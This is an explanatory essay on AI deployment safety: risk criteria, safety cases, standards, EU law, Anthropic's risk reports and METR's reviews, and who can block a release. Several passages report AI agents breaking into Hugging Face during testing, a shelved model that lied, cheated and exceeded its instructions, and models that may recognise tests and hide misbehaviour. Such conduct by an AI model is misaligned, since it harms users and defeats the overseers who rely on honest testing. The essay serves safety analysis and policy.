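California keeps developers' incident reports out of its public records and will publish an anonymous summary each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality should make developers more candid, as it does with pilots. But the aviation system also publishes pilots' accounts with the names removed. If California's summary left out how an incident happened, it would give other developers little to act on. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's incident rules requires developers to publish how much people use their systems, so the reports alone will not be enough to calculate incident rates.

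All these deadlines also depend on someone noticing the incident. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers it. Anthropic took two months to find and report the false tip, and OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face about a week after its agents began it. A developer with poor monitoring will discover and report fewer incidents, and so appear safer than a competitor that monitors more closely.

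## Deciding whether a system is safe enough to deploy

Hazard analyses, tests, proofs and accident counts are evidence about how dangerous a system is, but none of them can show that the risk is zero. Someone still has to decide from this evidence whether people may use the system, and that depends on how much risk is acceptable. Engineers have several ways of deciding how much is acceptable, and these can give conflicting answers for the same system.

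### Three criteria for one shuttle

The simplest criterion is a fixed maximum failure rate. US and European regulators require that each kind of failure that would destroy an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this limit from past accident rates. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's own systems, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the risk equally among them.

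British safety law mostly requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for a system has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends this principle for AI as well. For driverless cars, developers and regulators often use another criterion, that the car should do better than human drivers.

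Suppose a city wants 100 driverless shuttles that will each run 5,000 hours a year at an average of 20 kilometres an hour. Engineers estimate that the shuttles will cause one death per 200 million kilometres, or one per ten million hours. Human drivers on the same streets cause twice as many deaths per kilometre. A better sensor would halve the number of deaths the shuttles cause and costs £3,000 per shuttle.

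| Criterion | Shuttles as designed | Shuttles with the better sensor |
|---|---|---|
| At most one death per billion hours | Fail, by a factor of 100 | Fail, by a factor of 50 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fail | Pass |
| Fewer deaths than human drivers | Pass | Pass |

The middle row requires comparing the cost of a safety measure with its benefit. Over ten years the fleet would cause half a death on average, and the sensor would prevent a quarter of one. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, which makes the sensor worth £500,000. It costs £300,000, so the operator has to fit it. Putting an attendant on every shuttle would cost about £10 million a year and prevent deaths worth at most £50,000 a year, so the operator doesn't have to do that.

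Although the fixed number looks the strictest, its strictness depends on the value somebody chooses. In its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, the European Commission suggested one death per ten million hours, which the shuttles just meet even without the better sensor. A very strict number can also lead to more deaths, because twice as many people will die if the city rejects the shuttles and keeps its human drivers.

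Being safer than human drivers is a weak requirement when a cheap improvement could make the system safer still. A system can also lower the average risk while raising it for some people. For example, a shuttle that halves deaths overall might still hit more people in wheelchairs than human drivers do. For many AI agents, there is no human accident rate to compare against, since nobody has counted how often office workers delete each other's files.

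Catastrophic risks are harder still. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of wiping out humanity, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think the "reasonably practicable" principle eases this problem, but it does not seem to. If the harm counts as infinite, no safety measure is too expensive, and nobody could deploy the model. If it is instead valued as eight billion deaths at £2 million each, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, or eight expected deaths, is worth only £16 million.

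Jackson and colleagues describe another approach, drawn partly from the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines, that treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefits. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found a similar approach in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, which all combine firm guarantees against the worst events with probability estimates for the rest. They want the same for AI, but concede that nobody can give firm guarantees about a model whose workings are opaque.

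### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and railways, oil platforms and military aircraft later adopted it. The argument starts with one claim about the whole system and splits it into smaller claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. A good safety case also includes the assumptions and the doubts. A very short one for the shuttle might look like this:

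```
CLAIM: The shuttle is acceptably safe on the hospital route, by day, at up to 20 km/h
  CLAIM 1: It stops for anyone who steps out at least 8 metres ahead
    Evidence: 600 varied track tests without a failure
    Assumption: The brakes slow it by at least 3 metres per second squared
    Doubt: Ice weakens the brakes
    Answer: The service closes when the road is colder than 3 °C
  CLAIM 2: If the driving software misses somebody, a backup applies the brakes
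    Evidence: Engineers verified the backup's code and tested it separately
    Doubt: Mud could blind both systems at once
    Answer: The backup has its own scanner and stops the shuttle if the scanner is dirty
  CLAIM 3: Staff will find hazards that this argument has missed
    Evidence: They review every hard stop within a day and can suspend the service
```

Writing the argument down lets a critic challenge each line. By the rule of three, 600 tests without a failure show only that the shuttle misses at most one person in 200. If 1,000 people a year step out in front of the fleet, it could miss up to five of them, so the argument depends heavily on the backup. The critic should also look for omissions. For example, the argument does not address standing passengers, who may fall and break a hip when the shuttle brakes hard.

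The argument that a system is safe may also be wrong. Suppose its developers estimate in a safety case that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the safety case contains a serious mistake, and that the real chance of disaster is one in 1,000 if it does. The overall risk is then about one in a million (0.001 × 0.001), a thousand times the estimate. Once the estimated risk is low enough, better test results hardly reduce the overall risk, because most of it comes from possible mistakes in the argument.

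### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft based on a 1940s airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and reached a very hot air duct. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

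Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, although its purpose was to find such dangers. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the company's reports. In 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, a near miss that should have made everybody re-examine the risks.

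Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The inquiry recommended shorter safety cases, written by people who know the aircraft. It also recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger instead of defending a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues say that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Safety engineers call a document that only confirms what everyone already believes "paper safety".

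A safety case encourages confirmation bias because it starts with the conclusion its authors hope to reach, that the system is safe enough to deploy. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a product will find it easier to collect evidence for that conclusion than against it. The doubts recorded in the safety case are therefore its most important part, and someone with nothing to gain from the launch should write some of them.

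### What the standards require of machine-learned parts

Several standards tell engineers how to build such an argument when part of the system is a neural network.

| Document | What it covers | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (2020) | Autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles | Write a safety case for the whole product, including its training data, and track measurements in use that would show the argument is failing |
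| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards in road vehicles when nothing has broken | Search for situations that the sensors or software handle badly, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI inside road vehicles | Derive safety requirements for the model from those for the vehicle, control the quality of the data, and argue that the model meets its requirements |
| Concept paper on machine learning, second issue (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, 2024) | AI in aviation that assists people or works alongside them | Define the operating domain, show that the training data covers it, and estimate how well the model will do on new data |

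These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The aviation agency's paper applies only to models that stop learning before they go into use, and does not cover AI that flies without human supervision. In November 2025 the agency proposed more formal guidance on the same subject.

ISO 21448 is the standard that best fits the Tempe crash, in which no part of Uber's car had failed. It divides situations into four groups, according to whether they are dangerous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers change the design to make known dangerous situations safe, and look for unknown ones through driving, simulation and analysis. A pedestrian outside a crosswalk was an unknown dangerous situation for Uber's software designers.

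None of the four documents sets a maximum failure rate for a neural network, so developers have to choose and justify one. This is sensible, because a network that recommends a parking space can safely fail far more often than one that detects pedestrians. But a company can follow every step and still reach the wrong answer, as BAE Systems did with the Nimrod. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment for this reason, although this doesn't guarantee the right answer, since the Nimrod also had an independent adviser.

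### AI as a safety component under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires some of these practices. It defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the system suitably accurate and robust. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not set a numerical limit.

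These rules for products do not apply yet. The Act as passed in 2024 sets their start at August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028. The Commission also proposed delaying the rules for safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

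Most of the high-risk rules would not apply to the driverless shuttle, even after they start. Road vehicles and aircraft have their own approval systems, and the Act only requires EU lawmakers to take its requirements into account when they update those systems. The shuttle's maker would need approval under the 2022 rules for automated vehicles.

### Models with no operating domain

The shuttle's safety case starts with a route, a speed limit and a time of day, but a general-purpose model has none of these. The same model may draft a letter and reconfigure a company's servers on the same day, so it is not obvious which use to specify when claiming that it is "acceptably safe for a stated use".

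To avoid having to cover every use, Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a developer argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe in any of them. They described four kinds of argument. The developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. If the model is too advanced for people to judge, the developer could rely on other AI systems that have proved trustworthy. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since drafted templates for the first two kinds, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies.

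Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think this research on AI safety cases uses the term without following the method. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in dangerous industries. That justification fails if the safety cases they write differ fundamentally from the ones written in those industries.

The biggest difference, in their view, is timing. Most safety cases for frontier models assess a finished model just before release and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and update it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument. For an AI model, those earlier decisions would include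 what to leave out of the training data, and whether to use a design that makes the model more capable but its reasoning harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI researchers define hazards. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that level. A safety engineer would treat the goal as the hazard and the amount of damage as its severity. They also found a template in which test evidence directly supported the claim that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument for why those tests were enough.

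Their own example covers two dangers, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, the developer has to show controls during development, at release and afterwards, write down the risk that remains, and name somebody who accepts it. For instance, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported a training method that cut the rate of hidden misbehaviour in their tests from over 10% to under 1%, and a named person would have to accept the risk that remains.

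The critique is persuasive about timing, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any decision about release. It also explains a disagreement among AI researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a fair complaint about paper safety, but that making a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risk.

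But a record of careful design is weaker evidence of safety for a neural network than for an aircraft. Aerospace engineers know how the thickness of a wing spar affects its strength, so a record of their design decisions helps predict how the wing will behave. AI developers could start the safety case earlier and record every choice they made in training, and still be unable to predict what the model will do. The 1% that remains after OpenAI's training method is also uncertain, because a model that has learned to recognise tests may misbehave more often outside them.

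Touzet and colleagues also argue that a safety case is no substitute for a model of the risks. A safety case supports a conclusion about the dangers its writers chose to discuss, whereas a risk model is supposed to cover all the important paths from a danger to a harm and estimate how likely each one is.

### Anthropic's risk reports

The closest thing to a real safety case for a frontier model is a series of reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for this kind of risk to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

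Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its argument about misalignment from eight claims. They include:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
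- Anthropic has considered the right dangers.

Four further claims support the one about unnoticed misalignment. They concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, how Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of the finished models. These claims may not be independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed that they were misaligned, and the same is true of tests on the new ones. A model good enough at hiding its behaviour could undermine both. Anthropic itself lists several such doubts, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

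In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

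The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the case for it. That leaves the first of Clymer's four arguments, that the model is too weak to do the harm. This argument is the easiest to test, but it will also be the first to fail as models become more capable. Anthropic would need the other arguments to work before then, and METR was not convinced that they did.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. They published more than three months after the date the assessment covered, so their review could improve the next report but not stop a release.

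METR's reviews seem to change Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research, and METR issued an updated review that anticipated corrections. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

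An assumption can also be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons had contained a gap for eleven months, and it had to revise an earlier risk rating. That filter was meant to stop deliberate misuse, not accidents, but an undetected gap in a monitor for accidents would weaken a safety case in the same way.

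### A release that did not happen

In September 2026, an assessment stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and people expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On September 28, after a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In tests, the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for further directions.

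Cancelling a finished model weeks before launch is expensive, so OpenAI's tests evidently influence its release decisions. The decision seems to have been as much about accidents as misuse, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides this could harm the customer using it. The cancelled model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

OpenAI set "the bar" itself, and nobody outside the company can tell how far below it the model fell, or whether OpenAI would have held to it if a rival had been about to launch something better. Shelving a model also doesn't protect staff, who may already have used it for weeks. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well.

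### Who gets to say no

A developer knows the most about its model and can act fastest, but it also profits from deployment and can change its own rules. Anthropic once promised to slow down or stop if it could not show that its risks were under control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the latest version of the company's safety policy drops this promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

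An outside evaluator has less to gain from deployment than the developer does, but it needs to see the evidence to judge the risk. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic has no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to a Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), but the company can still remove confidential information. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

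The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. An accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority to stop Anthropic. But it goes too far to say that METR is therefore no check at all, because it can still embarrass the company. Its reviews have criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public and seem to have led to corrections.

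Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the debate about auditors is premature. An auditor checks claims against a standard, but AI companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that could be proved false. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Without shared methods, an auditor can offer only another opinion. Cotra also argues that standards cannot develop if the evidence stays secret.

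A regulator that can refuse approval faces the same shortage of methods, but it can at least make a developer wait. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Waymo's cars off the freeways without having to show how many deaths they would have caused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict or recall a general-purpose model, but developers do not need its approval to release one. US law gives no federal agency such a power over frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

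The decision would depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator accepts one serious failure in 10,000 tasks, and a model completes 1,000 test tasks without any. The developer cannot show that the model meets the limit, which would take about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure, and the regulator cannot show that the model exceeds it. The model needs more testing before release if the law requires the developer to prove safety, but it goes on sale if the regulator must prove danger. Mowshowitz reports that Calvin criticized Anthropic partly because a draft bill it had shared with Congress seemed to set a very high standard for the government to meet before it could block a company's systems.
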